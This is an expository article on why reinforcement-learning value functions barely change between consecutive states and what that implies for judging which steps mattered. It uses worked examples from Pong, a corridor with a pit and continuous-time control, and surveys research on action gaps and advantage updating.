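# Why value functions change little between consecutive states, and what this means for judging which steps mattered in reinforcement learning

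## Values, action values and the question of which steps mattered

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The agent acts on an environment, such as a video game, a robot's body or a power grid. A trained agent can make hundreds or thousands of choices before it wins or loses, and people who want to debug it or decide whether to trust it tend to ask which of those choices decided the result. As part of their training, many agents learn a value function, which forecasts the reward still to come. This forecast barely changes over long stretches, though one might expect it to jump at the moments that mattered.

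### The vocabulary, in a game of Pong

Pong is the Atari version of table tennis. The agent controls one paddle and a simple built-in program controls the other. At each time step the agent receives a state, in practice the last few frames of video, because a single frame does not show which way the ball is moving. It then chooses an action: up, down or stay. Its policy, written π, is the rule it uses to choose. This rule may be partly random, so π(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s. The agent then receives a reward, which is +1 when the ball gets past the opponent, −1 when it gets past the agent, and 0 on every other step. Nearly all steps have a reward of 0.

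Since single rewards are so rare, the theory works with the return, the total reward from step t onward:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.99, a point won 20 steps from now counts for about 0.82, and a point won 100 steps from now for about 0.37.

Nobody knows the return in advance, but it has an average. The value of a state is the return to expect from there if the agent keeps following its policy, and the action value is the return to expect if the agent first takes some particular action a and only then goes back to its policy:

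V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

Q(s,a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

V is the average of the action values, each weighted by how often the policy picks that action. Subtracting one from the other gives the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's own average choice:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

In this example, which uses invented numbers, one rally is a whole episode and there is no discounting, so V is the probability of winning the point minus the probability of losing it. The ball is about to arrive, a little above the paddle. If the agent moves up, it hits the ball squarely and wins the rally nine times in ten, so Q(up) = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If it stays put, the ball hits the paddle's edge and the return is weaker, so Q(stay) = 0.6. If it moves down, it misses, so Q(down) = −1. If the policy picks these actions with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, then V = 0.72 + 0.048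 − 0.02 = 0.748, which is about an 87% chance of winning the point. The advantages are +0.052 for up, −0.148 for stay and −1.748 for down. Moving up is the right move, but its advantage is tiny because the policy nearly always chooses it, so V is already close to Q(up).

The last quantity compares two forecasts made one step apart. The temporal-difference error, or TD error, is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the present one:

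δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The TD error is the amount by which the latest step revised the forecast. If the agent in the rally moves up, it collects no reward and arrives in a state worth 0.8, so the TD error is 0 + 0.8 − 0.748 = 0.052. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* gives the example of a commuter who keeps re-estimating the drive home, where the "reward" is minutes spent. On leaving the office, the commuter expects the trip to take 30 minutes. Five minutes later, at the car, it is raining and the estimate is 35 more minutes, so the TD error is 5 + 35 − 30 = +10. The highway is faster than expected (−5), then a slow truck blocks a narrow road (+5), and following it to the home street adds another 3.

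### Exact values and a network's estimates

These formulas describe exact quantities. Once the policy, the rules of the environment and the discount factor are fixed, each state has one correct value, V(s), even if no one can calculate it. A different policy has different correct values, even in the same environment.

An agent that plays from video has no access to the true values. It has a neural network that takes in a state and outputs an estimate of its value, which training has improved indirectly. A common method is bootstrapping, in which the training target for one state's value is itself partly an estimate: the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The commuter does the same when raising the 30-minute guess as soon as the rain starts, without waiting to get home.

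In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) built a network with two internal outputs, one for V and one for the advantages, which it adds to give Q. They needed exact action values to measure its errors, so they used a toy maze of three corridors, which was small enough to compute them. They also warn that the two outputs may not be the true V and advantages. Adding a constant to the V output and subtracting it from every advantage leaves Q unchanged, so correct action values do not guarantee a correct V. The version they settled on leaves both outputs off by a constant, which they accepted in exchange for more stable training.

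The complaint that "values barely change" could be about the exact values or only the network's estimates of them. Flat exact values result from the policy and the task, so training the network better won't change them. If only the estimates are flat, the training is at fault, and the exact values might still show which steps mattered.

### Which steps decided the result?

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the question of which steps mattered to Marvin Minsky, who pointed out in 1961 that every success in a long task comes after a vast number of internal decisions. Researchers call the problem of dividing the credit among those decisions the credit assignment problem. The survey quotes half a dozen later restatements and finds that they agree on the informal notion, but there is no such agreement on the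 mathematics. Pignatelli and colleagues think it is unclear what separates credit from a general measure of an action's influence.

Credit assignment is a problem for the learner, which has to make some actions more likely and others less likely. It is also a problem for people who examine a finished agent, and they have had less research to draw on. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviews more than 250 papers and counts only 13 that explain a particular sequence of play. Four of those identify the elements that mattered most. One of the four rates each time step in a lost game of Pong as having low, medium or high importance for the defeat. A related group of eight works summarises an agent through its "critical states", but Saulières notes that they define the term differently.

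Some of that variation comes from disagreement about what "important" means, since the word is used in at least three senses. *IxDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023), a toolkit for inspecting trained agents, computes a separate score for each sense at every time step.

One way to judge a step's importance is by the level of V, which makes a step important when the situation is very good or very bad. The toolkit's score for this rescales V to run from −1 to 1 and is meant to capture a situation's long-term importance. In a small example from Pignatelli and colleagues, an agent has two actions in every state and earns a reward of 1 for reaching one particular square, but its first action alone determines whether it gets there. If the agent makes that first choice by coin toss and there is no discounting, V is 0.5 at the start and, after a lucky toss, 1 all the way to the goal. Ranking steps by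 the level of V then puts every later step above the first, even though only the first affected the outcome.

How much a step mattered can also mean how much V changed at that step. This works perfectly in the coin-toss example, where the forecast changes only once, at the first action. Sequeira and Gervasio measure the change in two ways, by the TD error and by the slope of V over the last few steps. They multiply the slope by 100 before compressing it to between −1 and 1, "to make the slope more prominent", so a rise of one hundredth of V's range in a single step already scores 0.71. The drawback is that forecasts also change because of events the agent didn't cause. The commuter didn't choose the rain or the truck, and in Pong, V rises when the opponent misses an easy ball, even if the agent did nothing notable.

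The remaining meaning is the spread of Q, or how much the outcome depends on which action the agent takes now. Wang and colleagues give the example of the driving game Enduro, where steering left or right matters only when a collision is close. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) observe in *StateMask* that a Pong agent can move at random for a few steps while the ball is flying away and lose little or nothing, but will probably lose the point if it moves at random as the ball arrives. In the rally with the invented numbers, the forecast moved by only 0.052 when the agent made the save, although the wrong action would have turned a likely win into a certain loss.

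Researchers do confuse these meanings. Cheng and colleagues test a baseline that ranks steps by V itself, and they credit it to two earlier works. One is HIGHLIGHTS, a method that picks short clips to show people how an agent behaves. According to Saulières, both of those works select states by their action values. If so, a poor score for the baseline is evidence against ranking steps by V, but little evidence about HIGHLIGHTS.

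### Compared with which other action?

Measuring how much a choice of action matters requires comparing two values. The first is usually the value of the best action or of the one the agent took, and the designer of the measure chooses the second. Comparing with the policy's own average gives the advantage, and comparing with the second-best action gives what researchers call the action gap. Comparing with the average under some default policy, often a random one, gives the lazy-gap. Comparing with the worst action gives the toolkit's "riskiness" score.

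These quantities differ substantially. The earlier save can be compared with another invented moment, in which the ball arrives slowly and every action returns it, but moving up sends it back at a steep angle that the opponent often misses. In this second moment, Q(up) is 0.5, Q is 0 for the other two actions, and the policy has the same probabilities as before.

| Best action compared with | The save | The winning shot |
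|---|---|---|
| the policy's own average | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| the second-best action | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| the average of a random pick | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| the worst action | 1.80 | 0.50 |

The winning shot and the save look equally trivial when compared with the policy's own average. The shot is more than twice as important as the save when each is compared with the second-best action, but the save is more important when the comparison is with a random action. Each of these comparisons is valid. Someone worried about an attacker who can tamper with the agent's actions has good reason to look at the worst action, while someone who wants to know whether the agent's finer judgement increased its return should look at the second-best. If two methods rank the steps of the same game differently, they may be making different comparisons, in which case both could be right.

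A measure's formula can also make a different comparison from its description. Sequeira and Gervasio describe riskiness as the best action value minus the worst, but their formula subtracts the probability of the second most probable action from that of the most probable. They used probabilities because their agents came from an algorithm that trains the policy directly. For the save, the formula gives 0.90 − 0.08 = 0.82 before rescaling. It would give the same result for the winning shot, because the policy favours one action just as strongly there.

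Cheng and colleagues used random actions as their comparison and found that their method ranked steps better than value-based scores did in two complex games, the card game DouDizhu and StarCraft II. They believe this is because a value function is trained to help the policy learn, so it tends to give similar values to consecutive states, and scores based on those values do a poor job of telling the important steps from the rest.

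## Why a good agent's true values barely change between steps

When an agent plays reliably well, its exact values, computed without a network or any training, change as little between steps as learned values do. This follows from a few lines of algebra. Training is therefore not needed to produce the flatness, though Cheng and colleagues attribute it to training.

### What the definition of value allows

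The return from any step is the reward collected on that step plus the discounted return from the next one. Averaging both sides gives the Bellman equation, on which most methods for learning values rest:

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state and r is the reward on the way to it. The average covers both the policy's random choices and the environment's chance events. Rearranging the equation gives the average change in value over one step:

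E[V(s′)] − V(s) = (1 − γ)E[V(s′)] − E[r]

At γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is one-hundredth of the next state's average value, minus whatever reward the agent collects on the way. If there is no reward, the average next value is simply V(s)/γ, which is about 1% more than V(s). Over 10 such steps the value grows on average by a factor of about 1.11, and over 100 steps by about 2.7. (A negative value moves away from zero at the same rate.)

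This growth works like interest. The value of a certain but distant reward rises as the agent approaches it, even if no step on the way is difficult. Some engineers use this rise as a sign of progress. In *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026), a trained policy acts whenever its estimated value exceeds a stored reference by a set margin. Otherwise, control usually passes to a fallback that provably reaches the goal.

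Frequent rewards don't make the average change larger. An agent that earns 1 on every step forever has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in every state. Discounting adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 per step and the reward subtracts 1, so the value stays at 100. If every reward lies between 0 and a maximum R, then values lie between 0 and R/(1 − γ), and both terms on the right-hand side lie between 0 and R. The average change therefore can't exceed R in either direction, which at γ = 0.99 is 1% of the possible range of values. This limit applies to every policy. Shorter time steps usually come with a γ closer to 1, which makes the percentage smaller.

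### Revisions that average out to zero

A small average doesn't rule out large changes, because big rises and big falls could cancel out. The change over any single step has three parts, namely the TD error, the growth from discounting and the loss of the reward just collected:

V(s′) − V(s) = δ + (1 − γ)V(s′) − r

Only the TD error δ can contain a surprise. It averages zero in every state, as long as the values are exact and the agent follows the policy they describe. This follows from the Bellman equation, because δ is r + γV(s′) minus V(s), and V(s) is by definition the average of r + γV(s′). For example, if the commuter could know at the office that the estimate would rise by five minutes, on average, on reaching the car, then the estimate at the office was five minutes too low.

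A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its present value. *Policy Evaluation and Temporal-Difference Learning in Continuous Time and Space* (Jia and Zhou, 2021) shows that the value of the present state plus all the reward collected so far is a martingale, and that this is equivalent to the Bellman equation. Most of the paper concerns continuous time, but it includes a short proof for ordinary step-by-step episodes without discounting. It also shows that in a random environment it is a mistake to train a value estimate by minimising its squared TD errors, because even perfect estimates have to move when something unpredictable happens, and this method favours estimates that move too little.

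How much the true values have to move during an episode depends on how uncertain the outcome is. The steps of a martingale are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. Without discounting, the squared TD errors of an episode therefore sum, on average, to the variance of the return. Suppose a token starts on the middle one of five squares and moves left or right by coin toss until it leaves the row. The reward is 1 for leaving on the right and 0 for leaving on the left. The squares have values of 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6, so every toss changes the value by 1/6. A walk lasts nine tosses on average, and 9 × (1/6)² = 1/4, which is the variance of a return that is equally likely to be 1 or 0.

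The same sum shows why a good agent's values change less between steps than a mediocre agent's. Suppose a game lasts 1,000 steps and ends in a return of +1 or −1. If the agent wins half the time, the variance of the return is 1, so the average squared TD error is 0.001 and a typical TD error (the square root of that) is about 0.03. If the agent wins 99% of its games, the variance is only 0.04 and a typical TD error is about 0.006. The better agent is almost certain to win from the start, so a typical step changes its expected return less.

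This limits only the total, and one step could still account for all of it, as the first action does in the coin-toss example from Pignatelli and colleagues. A value function shows a decision this clearly only if the agent might really have chosen either way.

### A corridor with one dangerous step

An agent walks down a corridor of ten states, s0 to s9. Leaving s9 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. In each state the agent can go forward or wait. Waiting wastes one step, except at s5, where it drops the agent into a pit with a return of 0. The discount factor is 0.99.

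A perfect agent always goes forward. For this agent, s9 is worth 1 and every earlier state is worth 0.99 times the one after it, which gives 0.914 at s0, 0.951 at s4, 0.961 at s5 and 0.970 at s6. s5 doesn't stand out, because value rises by 0.0097 from s5 to s6, compared with 0.0096 on the step before and 0.0098 on the step after. The TD error is zero at every step, including at the edge of the pit.

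Unlike the state values, the action values clearly distinguish s5 from ordinary states. In an ordinary state, waiting leaves the agent in the same state one step later, which loses 1% of the state's value, or about 0.01. At s5, waiting loses the entire 0.961, about 100 times as much. Yet s5 ranks fifth of the ten states by value, and the move out of it ranks fourth of the nine moves between states by increase in value.

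Now suppose the agent goes forward at s5 only with probability p, and still goes forward everywhere else. The value of s5 falls to 0.961p. If the agent goes forward, it reaches s6, which is still worth 0.970, so the TD error is 0.99 × 0.970 − 0.961p, or 0.961(1 − p).

| Probability p of going forward at s5 | V(s5) | TD error after going forward | TD error after waiting | Q(forward) − Q(wait) at s5 |
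|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.480 | +0.480 | −0.480 | 0.961 |
| 0.9 | 0.865 | +0.096 | −0.865 | 0.961 |
| 0.99 | 0.951 | +0.0096 | −0.951 | 0.961 |
| 1 | 0.961 | 0 | (never happens) | 0.961 |

The difference in value between success and failure is the same in every row, but the TD error after a successful step shrinks as p rises. At p = 0.99 it is 0.0096, about as small as the routine growth in value from discounting.

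The pattern holds for any number of actions. If the policy picks action a with probability p, then

A(s,a) = (1 − p) × [Q(s,a) − the average Q of the other actions]

where the average weights each of the other actions by how often the policy picks it. In the earlier Pong rally, the two actions other than up had a weighted average of 0.28, which is 0.52 below Q(up), and the agent picked one of them 10% of the time. Multiplying 0.10 by 0.52 gives the advantage of 0.052.

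The more reliably an agent handles a critical decision, the less its value function shows that the decision was critical, because V(s) already includes the agent's high chance of getting it right. If the agent instead chooses by coin toss in every state of the corridor, value rises by 0.47 on the step from s5 to s6 and by less than 0.02 on every other step between states. An unskilled agent's value function can therefore change sharply at the pit early in training, and that change shrinks as the agent learns to avoid the pit, even if its value estimates are exact throughout.

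Consistent behavior has this effect even when the agent is unskilled. An agent that always waits at s5 has a value of 0 in every state from s0 to s5 and a TD error of 0 on every step, including the step into the pit. If neither the policy nor the environment is random, exact TD errors are always zero, however good or bad the agent's decisions are.

### Where true values do jump

Exact values can still change sharply, and in the corridor the largest change comes at the end. When the agent leaves s9, it collects its reward, the episode ends, and the value drops from 1 to 0. The choice of action in s9 hardly mattered, because waiting there would have reduced the return by only 0.01. In a standard teaching example, an agent wanders at random over a grid with γ = 0.9, and one square gives a reward of 10 and moves the agent to the far edge. The value falls from 8.8 to −1.3 on that step. A ranking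 by raw changes in value would put this step near the top, even though all four of the agent's actions have the same effect. The TD error corrects for this by adding the reward back, which gives 10 + 0.9 × (−1.3) − 8.8, or zero apart from rounding.

Adding the reward back doesn't remove changes in value caused by chance events, such as an opponent's miss in Pong. Moving the token along its five squares involves no decisions, yet its value changes by 1/6 on every toss.

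Rare mistakes cause the jumps that are most useful for debugging an agent. In the corridor with p = 0.99, the TD error at s5 is less than 0.01 on about 99 passes in 100, and the remaining pass has a fall of 0.951. Over a whole game without discounting, the TD errors add up to the final return minus the value of the starting state. An agent that wins 99% of its games starts from a value of 0.98. Its TD errors sum to only +0.02 in a win, so the exact values may barely change, but the errors sum to −1.98 in a loss, so the values must fall somewhere during the game.

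Exact values are therefore more likely to show where a good agent lost than where it won, but only if the mistake is one the agent seldom makes. If it always mishandles a certain position, the value falls as soon as that position becomes likely, which may be long before the bad move, and does not change at the move itself.

### Close in time and close in state space

The claim that consecutive states have similar values is separate from the claim that similar-looking states do, which is often less reliable. For example, the ball may be about to arrive in two Pong states whose paddle positions differ by only a few pixels, so that the agent can still reach the ball in one but not in the other. These states look almost the same but have very different values. The agent doesn't pass from one to the other, so this difference isn't a change in value between consecutive steps.

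*On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning* (Harder and Peitz, 2024) analyses how much the values of neighbouring states can differ under a fixed policy. The answer depends on L, the largest factor by which the expected distance between two nearby starting points can grow per step. Discounting counteracts this growth by shrinking later differences in reward.

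If L is less than 1/γ, discounting wins. Provided that reward changes at a rate of at most C per unit of distance, the gap in value is at most C/(1 − γL) times the distance between the two states. Mathematicians call a function with such a limit on its steepness Lipschitz continuous. If L is greater than 1/γ, Harder and Peitz can guarantee only the weaker property of Hölder continuity, in which the gap is at most a constant times the distance raised to a power β, where

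β = ln(1/γ) / ln L

This power is less than 1 and can be tiny. With L = 1.5, it is 0.26 for γ = 0.9 and 0.025 for γ = 0.99. At 0.025, the two states would have to be more than a trillion times closer together to halve the bound.

A discount factor close to 1 therefore reduces the average change in value from one step to the next, but it weakens the guarantee that neighbouring states have similar values.

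An example from Harder and Peitz shows that value can differ greatly between two nearby states and still change little from one step to the next. The state is a number x between 0 and 1, the reward equals x, and each step raises x to the power 1.5. An agent that starts at exactly 1 stays there and earns 1 forever, so its state is worth 100 at γ = 0.99. An agent that starts at 0.99 slides towards 0, slowly at first and then fast, and its starting state is worth about 9.9. The two starting states are 0.01 apart, but their values differ by about 90. The second agent's first step, from 0.99 to 0.985, lowers its value only from 9.9 to 9.0.

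Value functions can be even rougher. If each step replaces x with 4x(1 − x) and γ is at least one half, the graph of V is jagged at every scale and has no slope at any point, a result that Harder and Peitz take from work published in 1983. They prove that adding a little random noise to every step gives such a function a slope everywhere, because each value then averages over many nearby starting points.

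A decision matters when the available actions lead to states with very different values. At s5 in the corridor, one action leads to s6, which has a value of 0.970, and the other leads to the pit, which has a value of 0. The difference between the two actions' values is the discounted difference between these state values. The record of a successful run includes only s6, which has almost the same value as s5.

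A function can be jagged or very steep without having any jumps. Harder and Peitz's results rule out jumps only if rewards vary continuously and neighbouring states separate at a limited rate. Real tasks can violate either condition, for instance when a reward switches on at a threshold, or when a robot's gripper either closes on an object or just misses it.

*One for All* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports breaks of this kind in MetaWorld, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. The researchers built a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) whose fixed weights carry out TD learning on whatever transitions it receives as input. They reported its errors only for the early part of each episode because, they say, the value function is "highly discontinuous" over the full range of states. In one example episode, where the task is to pick up an object and place it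 at a target, the size of the TD error stays near zero at first and later grows to around 10, while the returns are around 100.

This evidence is indirect, because the errors come from an approximator that can represent only certain smooth functions and could fit a steep function poorly as well as a discontinuous one. He and colleagues put the value at the start of this task at about 1.5 when there is no noise. With their discount factor of γ = 0.9, a value can rise smoothly from 1.5 to 100 over 40 steps without reward. They also suggest that rescaling the rewards can help. But multiplying every reward by the same number would not change the relative size of a discontinuity, so part of their difficulty may be the large range of the values.

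MetaWorld's true values plausibly have discontinuities, because so much depends on whether the gripper is holding the object. A network's estimates could only approximate them, since standard value networks are continuous functions, as Malaniya and colleagues point out. But the discontinuities need not appear in a successful episode. If the simulation and the policy are deterministic and no reward is negative, exact values can't rise by more than 11% per step at γ = 0.9. An arm that grasps the object every time would pass close to a discontinuity without any upward jump in value, even though a slightly misplaced grip would have been worth far less.

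## How the length of a time step shrinks the effect of one action

In the corridor, s5 stood out in the action values because a single wait there was fatal. Most actions have far less effect. Many agents act dozens of times a second, and the next few actions can usually correct a poor one. As time steps get shorter, the action values in a state move closer together, until they barely differ from each other or from V(s).

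### What one short action can change

Let δt be the length of a time step in seconds. To compare slow and fast control fairly, we have to treat r as a reward per second, so one step earns r·δt, and γ as a discount per second, so one step discounts by γ^δt. Without adjusting the discount, a faster agent would plan less far ahead in seconds. A discount factor of 0.99 per step makes an agent look roughly 100 steps ahead, which is ten seconds at ten steps per second but only two seconds at fifty.

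Suppose that while the agent holds action a, the state changes at a speed F(s,a). After one step the agent is at about s + F(s,a)δt. If V is smooth, with slope V′(s), the value there is about V(s) + V′(s)F(s,a)δt. The discount for one short step is about 1 + δt ln γ. Putting these into the definition of the action value and dropping terms in δt² gives

Q(s,a) ≈ V(s) + δt × [r(s,a) + V′(s)F(s,a) + V(s) ln γ]

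For a short time step of length δt, the action value Q(s, a) is approximately the state value V(s), which is the same for every action, plus δt times a term that depends on the action. Halving the time step therefore roughly halves the difference in Q between any two actions. In the limit as δt goes to zero, Q equals V and can't be used to tell which action is best. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier proved this for smooth deterministic problems in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (2019), and believe it also holds when the environment is random.

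With exact action values, this shrinkage wouldn't change the ranking of steps by gap, because every gap shrinks in the same proportion. A ranking based on estimated action values is less reliable, because a network's errors don't necessarily shrink along with δt.

### Advantage updating

Baird (1993) made this argument informally much earlier, in *Advantage Updating*, observing that one wrong action in a long sequence of good ones often reduces the total reward only slightly, while states that are far apart can have very different values. A function that has to represent both kinds of difference will tend to get the small differences between actions wrong, and the policy depends entirely on those.

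Baird's solution was to learn two functions. One is V, and the other is the advantage divided by the length of the time step:

A(s,a) = [Q(s,a) − the best Q in that state] / δt

Here the comparison is with the best action, so the best action scores 0 and worse ones score below 0. Dividing by δt cancels the shrinkage and gives the loss per second from taking a worse action.

The test problem was to steer a number x to zero. The action u is the speed at which x changes, and the agent receives a reward of −(x² + u²) per unit of time. With very short steps and no discounting, the value of a state is −x² and the best action is u = −x. The expression in square brackets in the formula above then equals −(x + u)². At x = 1, where the state's value is −1, doing nothing loses 1 per unit of time compared with the best action. The loss is about 0.1 over a step of 0.1, and 0.0001 over a step of 0.0001.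 The rescaled advantage is about −1 in both cases.

Baird compared advantage updating with Q-learning, the standard method for learning the action values of the best policy. For most step lengths, 100 learners of each kind trained in parallel until their average policy error fell below 0.001.

| Length of time step | Training steps, Q-learning | Training steps, advantage updating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 382 | 196 |
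| 0.1 | 239 | 214 |
| 0.01 | 1,003 | 216 |
| 0.001 | 9,032 | 216 |
| 0.0001 | 96,764 | 216 |
| 0.000001 | 10,524,463 | 216 |

Q-learning was slow because the part of Q that depends on the action was so small. Approximation error and noise don't explain the slowdown, because both methods used formulas that could represent the right answer exactly and this comparison had no added noise. In *Advantage Updating Applied to a Differential Game*, Harmon, Baird and Klopf reported the same pattern in a second problem. Advantage updating converged at every step length, but Q-learning failed to converge when the steps became short.

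### Deep networks and faster control

Tallec and colleagues applied this idea to deep networks. Their method, Deep Advantage Updating, represents the action value as V(s) + δt·A(s,a), with separate networks for V and A. It forces A to be zero at the action the policy would choose and makes the learning rates proportional to δt.

They compared it with DDPG, a widely used deep method for continuous actions that learns ordinary action values, on five simulated control tasks. They varied the time step, measured training in simulated time, and averaged the results over five runs. On the Pendulum, BipedalWalker and Ant tasks, the new method did reasonably well at every step length. With shorter steps, DDPG got worse on Ant and Half-Cheetah and more erratic on Pendulum. Cartpole was too noisy to interpret. On Half-Cheetah, the new method may also have depended on the step length. They suggest this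 is because the simulated animal can settle into bad habits, such as walking on its head or back. These habits create discontinuities in the value function, and the proofs assume there are none.

The swing-up pendulum has a clearer discontinuity. From some starting positions the agent can push the pendulum straight to the top, and from others it must first swing it back and forth. The optimal value jumps at the boundary between these two groups of positions. An agent exactly on that boundary can lose a fixed amount of value through one action, however short.

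The gap between action values shrinks with δt where the value function is smooth but stays large at a boundary. If the action values were exact, faster control would therefore make the boundary stand out more from its surroundings. The pit in the corridor would stand out like this if even the briefest hesitation at s5 were fatal. But if a fall took a full second of waiting, and that second were divided into fifty steps, most of those steps would be harmless.

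### Small gaps in Atari games

Atari agents typically choose an action every four frames, or 15 times a second. In the game Seaquest, Wang and colleagues found that a trained agent's average action gap was about 0.04, while the average state value was about 15. An error of 0.3% of the value is enough to swap the best and second-best actions, and they warn that a little noise during training can abruptly change the policy. Short time steps are probably only part of the cause, because Seaquest has 18 actions and the gap is small whenever any of the other 17 is nearly as good as the best.

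Their dueling network estimates the large quantity, V, separately from the small advantages. Its first layers process the screen, and the network then splits into two streams. The value stream outputs one number, and the advantage stream outputs one number per action. To estimate each action's value, the network subtracts the average advantage from that action's advantage and adds V. Every training update adjusts the value stream, whichever action the agent took, whereas an ordinary network updates only the value of that action. In the three-corridor maze, the two designs learned about equally fast with five actions, and the dueling network did better when the researchers added 5 or 15 more actions that did nothing. It also beat a single-stream network of similar size on 43 of 57 Atari games.

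Wang and colleagues then computed saliency maps, which show how strongly each stream's output responds to a small change in each pixel. In the driving game Enduro, the value stream responded to the score and the road, particularly the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage stream responded to very little when the road ahead was clear, but it responded to the car in front when one was close. This is consistent with value depending on everything that affects future reward, and advantage depending only on what the next action can change. However, the published maps cover only two moments of one game, and they show which pixels affect each output, not how far apart the action values are.

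Separating the streams doesn't remove the dependence on δt. Tallec and colleagues point out that the dueling network still learns from the sum of its two streams in the standard way, without rescaling either.

Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, instead changed the definition of the action value. An ordinary action value has the agent take action a only once, but in their "consistent" version, the agent takes it again if it leads back to the same state. They proved that this change preserves the best policy and never makes the gaps smaller.

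In the corridor, waiting once in an ordinary state lowers the perfect agent's return by about 0.01. Under the new definition, an agent that waits keeps waiting forever, so waiting is worth 0 and the gap equals V(s) in all ten states. Waiting at s5 was already worth 0, so its gap stays the same, but it drops from by far the largest to the fifth largest.

A second method in the same paper, adapted from Baird's later work, preserves the ranking of actions. It lowers each action's training target by a fraction α of the difference between the best action's current value and its own. With exact values, this multiplies every gap by 1/(1 − α), so α = 0.9 makes each gap ten times larger.

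Bellemare and colleagues tested the consistent version on a simulated bicycle that the agent must balance and ride to a goal a kilometre away. Each step lasts a hundredth of a second, and a successful ride takes 50,000 steps or more. They stored values on a coarse grid. Each cell covered 36 degrees of direction, while one step turns the bicycle by less than a fifth of a degree. With the consistent version, the agent learned to balance and to reach the goal sooner than with the ordinary version, which at first produced policies that circled the goal forever. On 60 Atari games, the second method scored significantly higher than the standard deep Q-network on 37 and lower on one. Along a recorded episode of Space Invaders, it gave much larger action gaps and lower, more realistic values.

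*Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler change, a final layer that multiplies the mean of the network's outputs by a constant and adds the result to each output. With a constant of 2, outputs of 3 and 1 become 7 and 5. The actions then share most of their value without a separate stream to learn it. Across 57 Atari games, this widened the action gaps, improved overall scores and greatly reduced the overestimation of values. The size of a learned gap, and any importance score built from it, therefore depends on the training method as well as the game.

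### The noise that rescaling leaves behind

Dividing by δt corrects the scale of the advantage but doesn't make it easier to measure in a random environment. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which this is easy to calculate. An agent can stand still or drift to the right at speed 10 with random jitter. Its reward at each instant is its position, the episode lasts 10 units of time, and its policy is to stand still.

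If the agent first drifts for a short time δt, it ends up 10δt further right on average and collects about 100δt more over the rest of the episode. The jitter moves it by a typical distance of √δt, which changes the return by about 10√δt in either direction. At δt = 0.01, the average effect and the noise are both about 1. At δt = 0.0001, the average effect is 0.01 and the noise is 0.1, so the error of the average falls to the size of the effect only after about 100 trials. Dividing these last two numbers by δt gives 100 and 1,000, which leaves their ratio unchanged.

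Wiltzer and colleagues proved that the return distributions of different actions also converge as δt shrinks, but that they can do so more slowly than their averages, in proportion to √δt. They built a method that learns the difference between these distributions and divides it by √δt. In simulated option trading based on data from ten stocks, it beat every competitor, including the methods that divide by δt, at all but the two lowest trading frequencies. The average effect of an action still vanishes under their scaling, but they found it easier to estimate a small average with moderate noise than a moderate average with enormous noise.

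Later work mostly builds on the rescaled advantage. In 2023, Jia and Zhou gave it a general form for random environments. *Boundary-aware Reinforcement Learning for Hypercube State Spaces via Deterministic Policy Gradient* (2026) describes this form as a "little" q-function that replaces the "big" Q, which collapses into V. *Continuous-Time Policy Gradient from Discrete Data* (2026) defines the advantage directly as a rate, the change in value per unit of time from holding an action briefly and then returning to the policy. *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (2026) approximates Q as V plus q.

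Some practical problems remain. *A Model-Free Continuous-Time RL Algorithm from Discrete-Time Off-Policy Data with End-to-End Guarantees* (2026) criticizes methods such as Deep Advantage Updating for having to train two functions together, and looks for a single function with the right scale. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) deals with guarantees that limit the reward lost while learning. Many of these limits grow with the number of decisions, so they become useless as more decisions are made per hour. The paper looks for conditions under which the guarantees hold at any decision frequency.

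### A decisive stretch with no decisive step

A rescaled advantage still describes one action at a time, but some outcomes depend on many actions together. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) points out that a wrong move in Pong is harmless while the ball is far away, because the agent still has time to correct it. The same is true of the next few moves, but if the agent keeps making wrong moves, it eventually runs out of time to correct them.

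Suppose the ball arrives in 20 frames and the paddle needs 8 frames of movement to get into place. In each frame the agent either moves towards that place or stays put. As in the earlier rally, hitting the ball is worth 0.8 and missing it is worth −1, with no discounting. A prompt agent moves for the first 8 frames and then waits for the ball. Its value is 0.8 throughout, so its TD errors are all zero. If it stayed put in any one of the first 8 frames, it could still arrive in time, so its return would not change. Yet if it stayed put for all 20 frames, it would miss the ball and its return would be 1.8 lower.

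In a smooth problem, the small losses from single steps can add up to the large loss from many. Here the loss from each single step is zero, so the sum is zero too. The agent can waste any 12 of the 20 frames without losing the point, but it loses the point if it wastes a 13th.

A second agent waits for 12 frames and then moves for 8. It makes as many moves as the prompt agent and hits the same ball, but it has no time to spare once it starts moving, so wasting any of those last 8 frames would lower the value by 1.8. Under a measure based on single actions, this agent has eight critical steps and the prompt agent has none. That is useful for judging how close each agent came to missing the ball, but it gives the prompt agent no credit for moving early.

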